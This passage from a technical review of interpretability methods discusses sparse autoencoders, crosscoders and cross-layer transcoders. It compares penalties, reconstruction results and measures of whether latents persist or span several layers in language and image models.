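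Whether checkpoints can share a dictionary depends on how far apart they are in training. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) takes a dictionary from step 3,000 of a Pythia-70M training run and applies it to step 143,000. A dictionary tested on its own checkpoint had an explained variance of 0.91. On the later checkpoint, the explained variance was −0.86, which is worse than always predicting the average vector. Applying a single rotation to the whole space raised it to 0.73. Most of the failure therefore came from a change of coordinates, and only the remaining gap could reflect features that had appeared or disappeared. In a small transformer trained on bracket sequences, a dictionary from step 30,000 still had an explained variance of 0.90 to 0.95 at step 58,000 without rotation.

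### Five constraints

| Constraint | What it requires | What goes wrong if the assumption is false |
|---|---|---|
| One dictionary, free supports | A latent has the same direction in every signal | A feature that changes direction appears as several latents, each active in part of the group |
| Shared support, encouraged by a penalty | Activating a latent costs less if it is already active elsewhere in the group | Small false activations appear where the feature is absent |
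| Shared support, enforced by joint selection | All signals use the same $k$ latents | Features present in one signal are lost, or take up a place in every signal |
| Shared code, separate decoders | A latent has one value for the whole group | A feature whose relative strength varies splits into several latents |
| Divided dictionary | Some latents belong to all signals and the others to one | A common feature learned twice looks like a difference, and an exclusive one in the shared part looks common |

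The table runs from free supports to equal values, but the constraints do not get steadily stricter. The first constraint is the loosest about supports but the strictest about directions. The divided dictionary comes last, even though it relaxes the shared code for some latents, because the user must also decide how much of the dictionary to reserve for each signal.

With the penalty, the false activations are small, because only small values cost almost nothing once a latent is active elsewhere in the group.

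Joint selection has a more visible drawback. If the eight signals are now layers, again with 25 active latents each, and 20 of these are common to all layers while five are exclusive to each, the group has 60 different latents. With $k = 25$, joint selection has to omit 35 of them. With $k = 60$, it can keep them all, but it also gives each layer 35 extra latents that may fit noise.

A shared code can exactly represent a feature that appears at only one of eight layers, because the latent's decoder vector can be zero at the other seven. A feature whose starting layer varies by token is harder to represent. If it can start at any of the eight layers and then keeps the same strength, it has eight linearly independent patterns of strength across layers, so a shared code needs eight latents to reproduce them.

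### Rotated images and the choice of constraint

One dictionary with free supports is a poor choice for transformed copies of an input, even if the network processes all the copies the same way. Image networks often have separate detectors for the same curve in different orientations. Rotating the image deactivates one detector and activates another, so the copies have different supports.

Gorton (2024), in *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry*, therefore used a shared code. The experiment took activations from an early layer of InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, for 32 copies of each image: 16 rotations and a mirror image of each. If $x_0$ is the activation vector for the original image and $x$ contains the vectors for all 32 copies, the group crosscoder computes

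$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e x_0 + b_e), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d f + b_d.$$

The encoder receives only the original image, and the decoder has to predict the activations for every copy. Each decoder vector has 32 blocks, one per copy. A latent can represent a curve at one orientation in the original, while its blocks contain the directions for the same curve after each rotation or flip. Gorton followed a single point of the image through all the transformations, and took points only from a circular area to avoid edge effects.

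Gorton compared pairs of latents by rearranging the blocks of one to match every possible rotation or flip, and recording the highest cosine similarity with the other. Latents grouped by this measure formed clearer families, such as curves and corners, than the latents of an ordinary SAE did. The blocks also showed the symmetry of individual latents. A curve latent's blocks matched themselves again only after a full turn, while a line latent's blocks did so after half a turn.

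The evidence is cluster plots and similarity maps for three latents, with no measure of how well the assumption holds. The code depends only on the original image, so if a feature disappeared from one copy of a particular image, this would show up only as reconstruction error.

### One dictionary for all layers

With free supports, the method does not force a latent to be active in several signals. If the supports match anyway, that is evidence for the stronger constraints.

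In *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*, Yun, Chen and colleagues (2021) fitted one dictionary to the activation vectors from every layer of BERT, a 12-layer language model. They required the latents to be non-negative and computed them with an iterative algorithm instead of an encoder. For each latent, they averaged its 1,000 largest activations at every layer. These averages changed smoothly with depth, and some peaked early and slowly declined while others rose to a late peak. Yun and colleagues concluded that the network carries a strong early feature through to the end with decreasing weight. But the 1,000 largest activations at one layer may come from different tokens than those at the next layer, so the averages do not show that a latent stays active for any one token.

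Their examples also show that a latent can keep its direction while its meaning changes. In later layers, one latent responded to unit conversions such as "56 inches (140 cm)". None of its 200 strongest activations were on unit conversions at layers 4 and 6, but 64.5 per cent were at layer 8 and 95.5 per cent at layer 10. At the earlier layers, it responded to parts of the pattern, such as parentheses and numbers. Another latent responded to "left" in all its senses at layer 0. At layer 4, its activation alone separated the verb from the other senses with an F1 score of 96.5 per cent, about the same as a BERT model fine-tuned to label parts of speech.

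Lawson and colleagues measured persistence for individual tokens. They trained multi-layer SAEs on five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and on GPT-2 small, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B. The main SAEs had 64 times as many latents as the model had dimensions, and TopK kept 32 latents for each activation vector. They divided the reconstruction error by the variance of the activations so that layers with larger-norm vectors would not dominate the loss.

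For a latent $j$ and a token $t$, they converted the activations $h_j$ into a distribution over layers:

$$P(L = \ell \mid j, t) = \frac{h_j(x_{t,\ell})}{\sum_{\ell'} h_j(x_{t,\ell'})}.$$

The variance of this distribution is zero if the latent is active at only one layer. Two ratios summarise the results:

| Ratio | What it compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| $\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(L \mid J)] \,/\, \mathrm{Var}(L)$ | The spread of one latent over many tokens, and the spread of all latents together | 54 to 88 per cent |
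| $\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(L \mid J,T)] \,/\, \mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(L \mid J)]$ | The spread of one latent for one token, and its spread over many tokens | 1 to 10 per cent |

The abstract describes the second difference as two orders of magnitude, which fits only the lower end of the range. An earlier version of the paper covered only Pythia models and gave a figure of about 1 per cent.

For example, in a 12-layer model with activity spread evenly over depth, the total variance in layer index would be 11.9. If the first ratio is 70 per cent, a latent has a variance of 8.3 over many tokens and between 0.08 and 0.83 for a single token. By comparison, a latent that is equally active at two adjacent layers has a variance of 0.25, one that is equally active at three has 0.67, and one that switches on halfway and stays on for the remaining six layers has 2.9. The measured values are averages,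 so some latents may persist across layers, but the typical latent does not.

The multi-layer SAE still reconstructed the activations well. For Pythia-70M, it left 7 to 14 per cent of the variance unexplained, depending on the layer, about the same as separate SAEs tested on their own layers. An SAE trained only on layer 2 left 10 per cent unexplained there but 43 and 44 per cent at the two neighbouring layers. A single dictionary can therefore fit every layer even when the supports differ between layers. *Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models* (2025) criticises training one SAE per layer as computationally demanding and redundant, but training a multi-layer SAE takes about as much computation as training a full set of single-layer SAEs on the same tokens.

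### Features that disappear and directions that drift

A latent can stop activating after one layer even though the feature is still present. If the feature's direction changes with depth, a latent with a fixed direction will miss it at the next layer, where another latent may activate instead.

Lawson and colleagues tested this with the tuned lens, a learned transformation that maps each layer's activations into the coordinates of the final layer. They applied it to activations from three Pythia models before passing them to the encoder. The spread for a single token rose only modestly relative to the spread over many tokens, and most latents were still active at few layers. Some of the rise may come from a smaller spread over many tokens, because the first ratio fell to about 40 per cent. The lens is also an imperfect test of drift because it is trained to predict the model's output from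 each layer, so it may not align features that have little effect on the next token.

They also looked for copies of the same latent at different layers. Such copies should have produced many pairs of very similar decoder vectors, but few pairs were that similar. This rules out copies that point in nearly the same direction, but not copies of a feature whose direction drifts a long way, since those would have low similarity.

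*Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) reports evidence of drift on this scale. It tracks 17 concepts through 29 models and compares each concept's direction at the start and end of the range of layers in which it forms. The mean cosine similarity over the 493 concept-model pairs was 0.285, whereas a direction that did not rotate would have given 0.970. The paper cautions that the figure depends on how finely the method divides the layers, since directions have less room to rotate within a short range.

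A fixed direction can also make a feature appear more persistent than it is. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) applies an SAE trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 small, unchanged, to other layers. The unexplained variance rose from 0.14 at layer 8 to 0.25 at layer 9 and 1.38 at layer 10. One latent was active on 1 to 3 per cent of tokens at layer 8 but on 84 to 99 per cent at layer 10, including ordinary words and commas. This increase does not show that a rare feature had become common. The effect should be weaker in a multi-layer SAE, which trains on all the layers, but even there, activity at many layers does not prove that a feature persists.

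The results of Lawson and colleagues are therefore evidence against a shared support, but they do not refute it. Crosscoders avoid the problem of drift by learning a separate direction for each layer. Lawson and colleagues began with a single code for all layers but abandoned it because one value per latent cannot show at which layers a feature is active. They also doubted that a joint code made sense when early layers mostly encode the token and its position while later ones encode the context. Joint selection with separate decoders is a possible compromise because it lets a latent's direction change between layers and its value fall to zero at any of them.

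### Checking the overlap before training

Separate SAEs offer a rough test of whether two signals belong in the same group:

1. Train one SAE on each signal, with the same width and L0, and a second SAE with a new random seed on one of the signals.
2. Match the latents of the two signals by how often and how strongly they are active on the same inputs.
3. On new inputs, count how many active latents have an active partner, and divide by L0.
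4. Repeat the count with the inputs of one signal shuffled, which gives the chance level, and then match and count again for the two SAEs trained on the same signal, which shows how much agreement training noise allows.

Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, measure activity on the same inputs by

$$\rho = \frac{\sum_t u_t v_t}{\sqrt{\sum_t u_t^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t v_t^2}},$$

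where $u_t$ and $v_t$ are the activations of the two latents on input $t$. They define it for two SAEs at the same place in a model, but the formula uses only activations, so it works for two layers or two models as well. They also prove that it can disagree completely with decoder similarity. Two latents can have identical decoder vectors and never be active together, or perpendicular ones and always be active together. Since a shared support is a claim about activity, and drift lowers decoder similarity, this measure is the better one for the check.

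Training noise usually makes the measured overlap lower than the true one. Suppose one SAE represents a feature with a single latent and the other splits it evenly among four latents, each active on different inputs. Suvorikova and colleagues show that $\rho$ is then $\sqrt{1/4} = 0.5$ for each of the four. One-to-one matching pairs the single latent with only one of them, so it misses the overlap on the inputs where the other three are active. Absorption also lowers the measured overlap, because one SAE switches off a general latent whenever a more specific one is active, while the other SAE keeps both on.

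Differences in sparsity between SAEs also add noise when matching their latents. In *Mechanistic Permutability*, Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024) matched the latents of public SAEs for Gemma 2 across layers by comparing their weights. A language model judged almost none of the matched pairs in the early layers to have the same meaning, and the share began to rise only after layer 10. Balagansky and colleagues attribute this mainly to the L0 of the SAEs, which varied widely in the early layers.

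Suppose, for example, that each SAE has an L0 of 32 and that 14 active latents have an active partner at the next layer. Suppose also that two SAEs trained on the same layer with different seeds agree on only 18, although the true overlap there is complete. The result of 14 then gives little reason to reject a shared support, even though it is well below the 22 or so at which joint recovery began to help in the two-signal theory. A result of 5, with a chance level of 4, would be a good reason to reject it. Dividing 14 by 18 does not give the true overlap between layers, because the latents that change with the seed may not be the ones that differ between layers.

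Latents that are active on most inputs often coincide by chance, which can inflate the measured overlap. The shuffled count shows how much of the overlap is due to them. Matching by activity can also pair different features that occur together, such as parentheses at layer 4 and unit conversions at layer 8. A joint code would merge such a pair into one latent, so a latent may have more than one meaning even when the overlap is high.

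When there are more than two signals, counting the different latents in the whole group is also useful. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026), a study of how unstable sets of active latents are, similarly describes a collection of activations by the union of their supports. After matching, eight layers with an L0 of 32 each can have anywhere from 32 to 256 different latents. Splitting and seed differences inflate this count, so it is an upper estimate of the $k$ that joint selection would need.

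## Training one sparse code for many layers

A crosscoder gives each latent one value per token, shared across a group of layers, and a separate decoder vector at each layer. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the method in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (2024). They asked readers to treat their note like results presented at a lab meeting, and later studies have qualified several of its findings.

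### Why several layers might need one code

One motivation for sharing a code across layers is that several layers may build a feature together. Most of what an MLP reads from the residual stream was already there for the previous MLP to read. Two adjacent MLPs therefore work almost in parallel, except that the second also receives the first one's output. If a network has more layers than a computation has steps, it may spread one step over both MLPs. For instance, the first might write a feature at strength 0.6 and the second might add 0.4 in a direction of its own. Lindsey and colleagues call this cross-layer superposition. A dictionary trained on either output alone would capture only part of the feature.

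The other motivation is that features persist across layers. Suppose features 1 and 2 are present at five successive layers, and MLPs combine them into feature 3, which is present at the last three. Separate SAEs need 5 + 5 + 3 = 13 latents, while an ideal crosscoder needs three. In a diagram of how the 13 latents affect one another, most arrows would run from a feature to itself at the next layer. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) mentions a real case from Anthropic's later circuit-tracing work, in which cross-layer latents replaced a chain of seven steps.

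A crosscoder can shorten explanations in the same way. If a latent reads from layer 1, writes to all later layers and influences another latent at layer 10, an analyst can trace the influence straight back to layer 1. Lindsey and colleagues warn that this causal account probably differs from what the network does. For example, if layer 6 strengthens a feature that would otherwise fade, a direct arrow from layer 1 to layer 10 leaves out that step.

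### From activations to loss

For each token, training goes through these steps:

1. Normalise the activation vector of each layer separately.
2. Multiply each vector by its own layer's encoder matrix, and add the results and a bias.
3. Apply the ReLU, which gives the code.
4. Multiply the code by each layer's decoder matrix to reconstruct that layer.
5. Add up the squared errors of all layers and a sparsity penalty.

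If $E_\ell$ and $D_\ell$ are the encoder and decoder of layer $\ell$, and $d_{\ell,i}$ is the decoder vector of latent $i$ at that layer, then

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} E_\ell x_\ell + b_{\text{enc}}\Big), \qquad \hat{x}_\ell = D_\ell z + b_\ell,$$

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \|x_\ell - \hat{x}_\ell\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \|d_{\ell,i}\|_2.$$

With a single layer, this is an ordinary SAE whose L1 penalty accounts for the lengths of the decoder vectors, so those lengths need not be fixed.

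The encoder outputs from all layers are summed before the ReLU, so a latent responds to their combined evidence. If three layers contribute 0.5, 0.9 and −0.2 to a latent with a bias of −0.4, its value is 0.8. Without the second layer, the total would be −0.1 and the latent would be inactive, even if its decoder vectors were equally long at all three layers. The loss does not force a latent to read from the same layers it writes to.

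If the layers were not rescaled first, those with the longest activation vectors would dominate the loss. In *Gemma Scope 2*, a collection of sparse dictionaries for Google's Gemma 3 models, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) note that activation norms can vary by orders of magnitude between layers and sites. They scale each layer's activations to a mean squared norm of one. After training, they fold the scaling into the weights so that users can supply raw activations. A latent's decoder norms are best compared across layers before this folding, because afterward they also reflect each layer's scale.

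### What each penalty charges for a weak decoder

The penalty above multiplies a latent's value by the sum of its decoder norms. The obvious alternative is the Euclidean norm of those norms, $\sqrt{\sum_\ell \|d_{\ell,i}\|_2^2}$, which treats all of a latent's decoder vectors as one long vector. For two layers and latents with a value of 1, the two versions charge the following amounts, before multiplication by $\lambda$:

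| Decoder norms at the two layers | Sum of norms | Euclidean norm |
|---|---|---|
| One latent, 1 and 0 | 1 | 1 |
| One latent, 1 and 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.005 |
| One latent, 1 and 1 | 2 | 1.41 |
| Two latents, one with 1 and 0, the other with 0 and 1 | 2 | 2 |

Adding a decoder of norm 0.1 to one of norm 1 increases the penalty by 0.1 under the sum but only by about 0.005 under the Euclidean norm. In general, a weak decoder of norm $\varepsilon$ adds $\varepsilon$ in the first case and about $\varepsilon^2/2$ in the second.

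This difference determines whether training keeps weak decoders. Suppose the second layer contains the feature at strength 0.1 and $\lambda = 0.4$. A decoder of norm $w$ in the right direction leaves a squared error of $(0.1 - w)^2$. As $w$ rises from zero, the error initially falls at a rate of 0.2, but the sum penalty rises at a rate of 0.4, so the best norm is zero. The Euclidean penalty hardly rises at first, and the best norm under it is about 0.083. With these settings, the sum penalty removes the second decoder whenever the feature's strength there is below 0.2. It also shortens the decoders it keeps, so a feature of strength 1 gets a decoder of norm 0.8 if the latent's value stays at 1.

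Choosing between the sum penalty and the Euclidean penalty is the same as choosing between L1 and L2,1 in the multiple-measurement problem. The length of a latent's contribution to a layer is its value times its decoder norm there. In a table of these lengths, with one row per latent and one column per layer, the sum penalty is the L1 norm and the Euclidean penalty is the L2,1 norm.

The last two rows of the table of costs show that the sum penalty does not directly reward sharing. One latent that serves both layers incurs the same penalty as two latents that serve one layer each. The incentive to share comes from the limited size of the dictionary, because merging two latents frees one for another feature. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues make a related argument about crosscoders for two models in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*. A shared latent incurs twice the penalty but also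 reduces the error in both models, so if a latent is worth having at all, a shared one is worth twice as much. When there are too few latents for all the features, training therefore favours the shared ones. The Euclidean norm rewards sharing even when latents are plentiful, because the merged latent's penalty is 1.41 instead of 2.

The sum is better for finding latents that belong to particular layers, and for comparing a crosscoder's loss with that of separate SAEs. A feature that is equally strong at 18 layers adds 18 units to the penalty under the sum, the same as in 18 SAEs, but only about 4.2 under the Euclidean norm. A crosscoder with the Euclidean penalty would so have a lower loss than the SAEs even if it had learned the same features. For other purposes, Lindsey and colleagues suggest the Euclidean version, which gives a better trade-off between reconstruction error and the number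 of latents active across the whole group. They used the sum in all their experiments.

TopK and BatchTopK charge nothing for decoder length. A latent uses one of the $k$ places whether it writes to one layer or to all of them, so a latent that reduces the error at many layers has an advantage over one that serves a single layer. Weak decoders also remain. If a latent is independent of the others, its best decoder vector at layer $\ell$, for centred activations, is

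$$d_{\ell,i} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[z_i x_\ell]}{\mathbb{E}[z_i^2]},$$

which is non-zero whenever the activations at that layer vary with the latent at all. In a residual stream, this will be true of most nearby layers. A long decoder vector in a TopK crosscoder is therefore only weak evidence that a feature belongs to a layer. The same applies to the L0 penalty of McDougall and colleagues, which charges a fixed amount for each active latent.

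TopK also has a scale problem, because it ranks latents by their values and a latent can have a small value just because its decoder vectors are long. In an SAE, fixing every decoder vector at unit length solves this. In a crosscoder, doing so at every layer would prevent a latent from being stronger at some layers than at others, so it makes more sense to fix the length of its stacked decoder vector.

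### Eighteen layers of one model

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder on the residual stream of all 18 layers of a model and compared it with 18 separate SAEs, using the same L1 coefficient for both. For each compute budget, they searched for the best combination of latent count and training steps.

| What they held equal | Result |
|---|---|
| Total number of latents | The crosscoder had a substantially lower loss |
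| Loss | The crosscoder needed about twice as much training compute at large budgets |
| Training compute, comparing error with the number of active latents in the whole model | The crosscoder gave a much sparser account |

The first two results are compatible because a crosscoder latent has an encoder vector and a decoder vector at every layer, so training it takes as much compute as training 18 SAE latents. If both are trained for the same number of steps, the factor of two implies that one crosscoder latent replaces about nine SAE latents. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that much of the structure at different layers is redundant, and that the crosscoder uses the latents it saves to represent other features.

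The third comparison adds up the active latents of all 18 SAEs, which counts a persistent feature 18 times. Part of the advantage therefore comes from counting each feature once. *Crosscoder*, an informal set of notes on the experiment, reports a 15- to 40-fold reduction in L0. The upper figure needs caution, because merging duplicates across 18 layers can reduce the count by at most a factor of 18. Any further reduction would have to come from another difference, such as a higher reconstruction error. Lindsey and colleagues also acknowledge that clustering the SAE latents after training might give a similar reduction, although random variation between SAEs would make this difficult.

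Later results look less favourable to crosscoders. *fmxcoders* (Demou, Koromilas and colleagues, 2026) trained crosscoders with 16,384 latents on eight middle layers of four language models, using BatchTopK with an average of 64 active latents. The crosscoders reconstructed activations less accurately than separate SAEs in all four models. Explained variance in GPT-2 small was 0.87 for the crosscoder and 0.93 for the SAEs, and in Gemma 2 2B it was 0.78 and 0.87. Each SAE appears to have had the same width and sparsity as the crosscoder. If so, the eight SAEs together had eight times as many latents, and up to eight times as many active ones. By the accounting above, the two methods then used roughly equal compute, and the 18-layer experiment also favoured SAEs at equal compute, so the two studies do not contradict each other. Separate SAEs are the better choice for someone with a fixed compute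 budget who mainly needs accurate reconstruction.

Demou and colleagues also give reason to doubt that crosscoder latents are about as interpretable as SAE latents, which Lindsey and colleagues reported as an anecdotal observation in 2024. Demou and colleagues tested how well latents identify properties of a text, such as its topic or programming language. Crosscoders scored 13 to 18 F1 points lower than SAEs in three of the models and about 2 points higher in GPT-2 small. Each result comes from a single training run.

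A loss summed over layers can also hide poor reconstruction at some of them. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) trained a BatchTopK crosscoder on 17 sites before and after the attention and MLP modules of TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a small model that writes children's stories. It then replaced activations with their reconstructions and scored the result on a scale where 1 is the original model's loss and 0 is the loss after setting a layer's MLP activations to zero. The score was above 0.9 on average in the first layer but only 0.13 in the last. The dictionary had 1,536 latents, only twice the width of the residual stream, so a larger one might do better.

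### How decoder norms and directions change with depth

To see whether latents belong to particular layers, Lindsey and colleagues plotted the decoder norms of 50 randomly chosen latents, each scaled to a maximum of 1. For most latents, the norms peaked at one layer and declined at earlier and later layers. Some declined suddenly, but many declined gradually and remained substantial at most or all layers. Since the sum penalty removes weak decoders, the norms far from the peak are unlikely to be leftovers from training.

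A gradual rise in a feature's strength across layers may mean that several layers build the feature together, or that one layer creates it and later layers amplify it. Lindsey and colleagues thought that choosing between these explanations would probably require analysing the circuits involved, and *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* still described both as open in 2026. A gradual decline is also ambiguous, because if activation vectors grow longer with depth, normalising each layer makes a feature that passes through unchanged look weaker at every step.

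Decoder norms also do not show which layers determine a latent's value. In the BatchTopK crosscoders of Demou and colleagues, norms were spread over most of the eight layers, but each latent's activation depended on only about two layers on average.

The directions of the decoder vectors varied more from latent to latent. Lindsey and colleagues illustrate the range with three examples. One latent's direction drifted over about as many layers as its norm took to decline. Another kept a fairly stable direction wherever it was strong. The third was present throughout the model, but its direction changed rapidly. Another 36 random examples suggested that most latents have much more stable directions than expected by chance, but still drift substantially, even across layers where their norms remain large.

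Lindsey and colleagues take the drift as a sign that residual connections do not simply carry these features forward. The drift also supports using separate decoders. Yun and colleagues used one dictionary for all layers and identified a feature across layers by its direction, whereas a crosscoder identifies it by the inputs on which it is active. This allows a feature's direction to drift, but it can also merge different features that occur together, such as parentheses at layer 4 and unit conversions at layer 8. The merged latent's decoder direction would change between the layers even if neither feature had rotated, so drift in a crosscoder's decoder vectors is weaker evidence of rotation than it first appears.

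### Limiting what a latent can read and write

The basic crosscoder is acausal because later layers can influence a latent that helps reconstruct earlier ones. This makes it unsuitable for tracing causes, since layer 10 cannot have affected layer 3. It also takes a lot of compute. The variants address these problems by removing some of the encoders or decoders.

| Variant | What a latent reads | What it reconstructs |
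|---|---|---|
| Acausal | All layers | All layers |
| Windowed | A few neighbouring layers | The same layers |
| Weakly causal | One layer | That layer and all later ones |
| Strictly causal, or cross-layer transcoder | The residual stream at one layer | The MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones |
| Before and after an MLP | The residual stream before the MLP | That residual stream and the MLP's output |

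Lindsey and colleagues did not find the narrow window they had hoped for, one that would keep most of the benefit of a joint code with less compute. As the window grew from one layer to all 18, the loss fell roughly linearly from the level of separate SAEs to that of the full crosscoder. A windowed crosscoder performed about as well as a smaller full crosscoder that used the same compute. This fits the pattern of decoder norms, in which latents span anything from a few layers to the whole model and so share no natural width.

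In the weakly causal version, each latent has one encoder but many decoders. For a given amount of compute, it did slightly better than the acausal crosscoder and slightly worse than separate SAEs. It needed three to four times as many latents to match the acausal crosscoder's performance. The comparison used a simple implementation that multiplies every latent by its decoder vectors, even when the latent is inactive. Lindsey and colleagues expected that software that skips inactive latents might make this version more efficient than separate SAEs.

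Such software matters more as the number of layers grows. If every layer has its own set of latents and each latent writes to its own layer and all later ones, four layers need 10 decoder matrices (4 + 3 + 2 + 1) and 18 layers need 171. McDougall and colleagues report that skipping inactive latents makes compute grow roughly linearly with the number of layers, although the number of parameters still grows quadratically. Their published crosscoders are weakly causal and cover four layers of each Gemma 3 model, at about 25, 50, 65 and 85 per cent of its depth. They have about 64,000 to a million latents and a target L0 of 50 or 150.

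To save more time, McDougall and colleagues started from SAEs they had already trained. Combining the SAEs gave many latents that represented the same concept at different layers. They therefore went through the SAEs from the earliest layer onwards, and whenever they selected a latent, they excluded the most similar latents at later layers. They measured similarity by the dot product of the earlier latent's decoder vector and the later latent's encoder vector. The combined dictionary had more active latents than they wanted, so they gradually lowered the target L0 over 50,000 training steps.

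After training, the decoder vectors were still fairly similar to their starting values. McDougall and colleagues infer that single-layer latents are good approximations to what a crosscoder needs to learn. But training may instead have stayed close to its starting point without finding the best solution, and only a run from a random start could distinguish these explanations. For the same reason, crosscoders initialised this way are not good evidence about how many features really span several layers.

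### Cross-layer transcoders

A transcoder predicts an MLP's output from its input, so it approximates what the MLP computes instead of reconstructing activations. In the cross-layer version, $z_\ell$ is the code that the encoder at layer $\ell$ computes from the residual stream just before the MLP. As *CLT-Forge* (2026), a software library for training these models, sets out, the prediction for a later MLP combines the codes of all layers up to that point. Leaving out the bias, it is

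$$\hat{m}_{\ell'} = \sum_{\ell \le \ell'} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell \to \ell'} z_\ell.$$

Each layer therefore adds its own code and shares only the latents in that code with later layers. For example, the prediction for layer 3 uses the codes of layers 1, 2 and 3, but the code of layer 3 does not affect the prediction for layer 2.

A cross-layer transcoder of this kind works at one token position, so it cannot reproduce attention. Lindsey and colleagues were exploring one solution, which is to record which tokens attend to which on a given prompt and hold that pattern fixed. Attention then acts linearly, and an analyst can trace how one latent influences another through it. The resulting explanation does not cover why the network produced that attention pattern.

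Later studies agree more about the simpler explanations than about accuracy. McDougall and colleagues generally found that cross-layer transcoders needed fewer latents than single-layer ones to account for a given share of the influence on a prediction. They illustrate this with one prompt on the 1B model. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations* (2026) found that the two types replaced the MLPs in an image model about equally well. Cross-layer transcoders had at most a slight advantage when they replaced only the activations of the token the model uses for classification. Both types did worse when they replaced all MLPs for all tokens.

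*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) compares both types with VPD, which decomposes a network's weights instead of its activations. VPD achieved a better trade-off between sparsity and accuracy than either, on all three measures of sparsity in the paper. Part of its advantage may come from the training objective, because VPD trains on the model's final output, whereas these transcoders minimised the reconstruction error at each layer.

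The same paper describes two ways to run any test in which transcoders replace all the MLPs at once. The encoders can receive the original model's residual stream, or the modified stream, which contains the errors of earlier replacements. If the replacements reproduced every MLP's computation exactly, the two tests would give similar results. A transcoder that does well only with the original stream may not work as a replacement for the whole network.

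### Before and after an MLP

Lindsey and colleagues also used a crosscoder to examine what a single MLP adds. The crosscoder's encoder reads the residual stream before the MLP, and its decoders reconstruct both that stream and the MLP's output. For each latent, they calculated what share of its total decoder norm belonged to the output. By this measure, the latents fell into three clear clusters: those present only before the MLP, those present in both places, and those present only in the output, which the researchers regard as newly computed.

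The MLP's output is added to the residual stream, so a feature that is missing from the output normally continues unchanged. A latent in the first cluster therefore does not represent a feature that the MLP deletes. The sum penalty may make the clusters look more distinct than they are. If the MLP writes a feature only weakly, the penalty can shrink the latent's output decoder to zero, which places the latent in the first cluster. Crosscoders for two models have the same weakness, since a latent can appear to belong to one model when both have the feature.

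For latents whose share was between 0.3 and 0.7, Lindsey and colleagues compared the directions of the two decoder vectors. The correlation was positive on average, but weak and widely varied. This suggests that MLPs often write an existing feature again along a different direction, which would explain some of the drift across layers. Suppose a feature has the vector (1, 0) and an MLP adds (0, 0.5). The cosine similarity between the old and new directions is 0.89. If four MLPs each add a vector of length 0.5 in a new perpendicular direction, the similarity with the original falls to 0.71.

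Because the encoder reads only from before the MLP, one can calculate which existing latents activate a new one. The contribution of latent $j$ to latent $i$ is $z_j\,(e_i \cdot d_j)$, where $e_i$ is the encoder vector of latent $i$ and $d_j$ is the decoder vector of latent $j$ before the MLP. In one example, a new latent was active on words expressing uniqueness, such as "special" and "exceptional". Its strongest inputs were latents for particular words of this kind in particular contexts. Lindsey and colleagues often saw this pattern, in which the MLP combines specific cases into a more abstract concept, but they did not count how often it occurred.

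This calculation explains how the crosscoder's encoder computes a latent's value, but the MLP may combine the same features differently. *Interactions between crosscoder features* measures each latent's contribution to an MLP neuron by multiplying the latent's decoder vector by the neuron's input weights and by the latent's value. In the standard crosscoder, the largest contribution made up on average only 30 per cent of the total absolute contribution. Each neuron can therefore still receive a mixture of many inputs when the code has few active latents.

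The paper reduces this mixing by penalising every contribution except the largest. The penalty could raise the largest contribution to 60 per cent of the total with almost no increase in reconstruction error, and to 92 per cent with an increase of about a quarter. In the second layer, keeping only the largest contributor at each neuron preserved 10 per cent of performance in the standard crosscoder and 63 per cent in one trained with a moderate penalty. A penalty five times as strong halved the performance of the full reconstruction.

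## Checking whether a cross-layer feature really draws on several layers

A crosscoder latent has an encoder vector and a decoder vector for every layer in its group, so it formally involves all of them. Researchers usually judge how many layers matter by comparing the decoder norms. Demou and colleagues compared this method with a direct test, in which they removed one layer at a time from the encoder's input and recorded how much the latent's value changed. The two methods produced very different results.

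### Norm coherence and functional coherence

Both of their scores divide a total over all layers by the largest value at any one layer. Norm coherence applies this to the decoder norms of latent $i$:

$$c_i^{\text{n}} = \frac{\sum_{\ell} \|d_{\ell,i}\|_2}{\max_{\ell} \|d_{\ell,i}\|_2}.$$

Functional coherence applies it to the relative change in the latent's value when zeros replace one layer's activation vector:

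$$S_i^{\ell} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left|\frac{z_i(x) - z_i(x^{(-\ell)})}{z_i(x) + \epsilon}\right|\right], \qquad c_i^{\text{f}} = \frac{\sum_{\ell} S_i^{\ell}}{\max_{\ell} S_i^{\ell}}.$$

Here $x$ contains a token's activation vectors at all layers, $x^{(-\ell)}$ is $x$ with the vector at layer $\ell$ set to zero, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Both scores are 1 if one layer accounts for everything and $L$ if all $L$ layers contribute equally.

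Suppose that removing each of three layers changes a latent's value by 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. Its functional coherence is $1.0/0.8 = 1.25$. If its decoder norms are 1, 0.9 and 0.8, its norm coherence is $2.7/1 = 2.7$. The latent appears to belong to all three layers when judged by its decoder norms, but the removal test suggests that most of its value comes from one.

The crosscoder that Demou and colleagues trained on eight middle layers of Pythia-410M showed the same contrast. Its average norm coherence was above 7 out of a possible 8, while its average functional coherence was about 2.

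The high norm coherence is less surprising given that their crosscoders used BatchTopK, which does not remove weak decoders. The sum penalty used by Lindsey and colleagues does remove them, so it would probably give lower norm coherence, but it would not directly change which layers the encoder reads from.

### Shared factors and missing layers

Demou and colleagues attribute the low functional coherence to two properties of crosscoders. The weights at different layers are separate parameters, so nothing ties what a latent represents at one layer to what it represents at the next. The reconstruction loss also does not depend on where a latent's value comes from. A latent that reads only from layer 9 incurs no more loss than one that reads from all eight layers if both give the same value.

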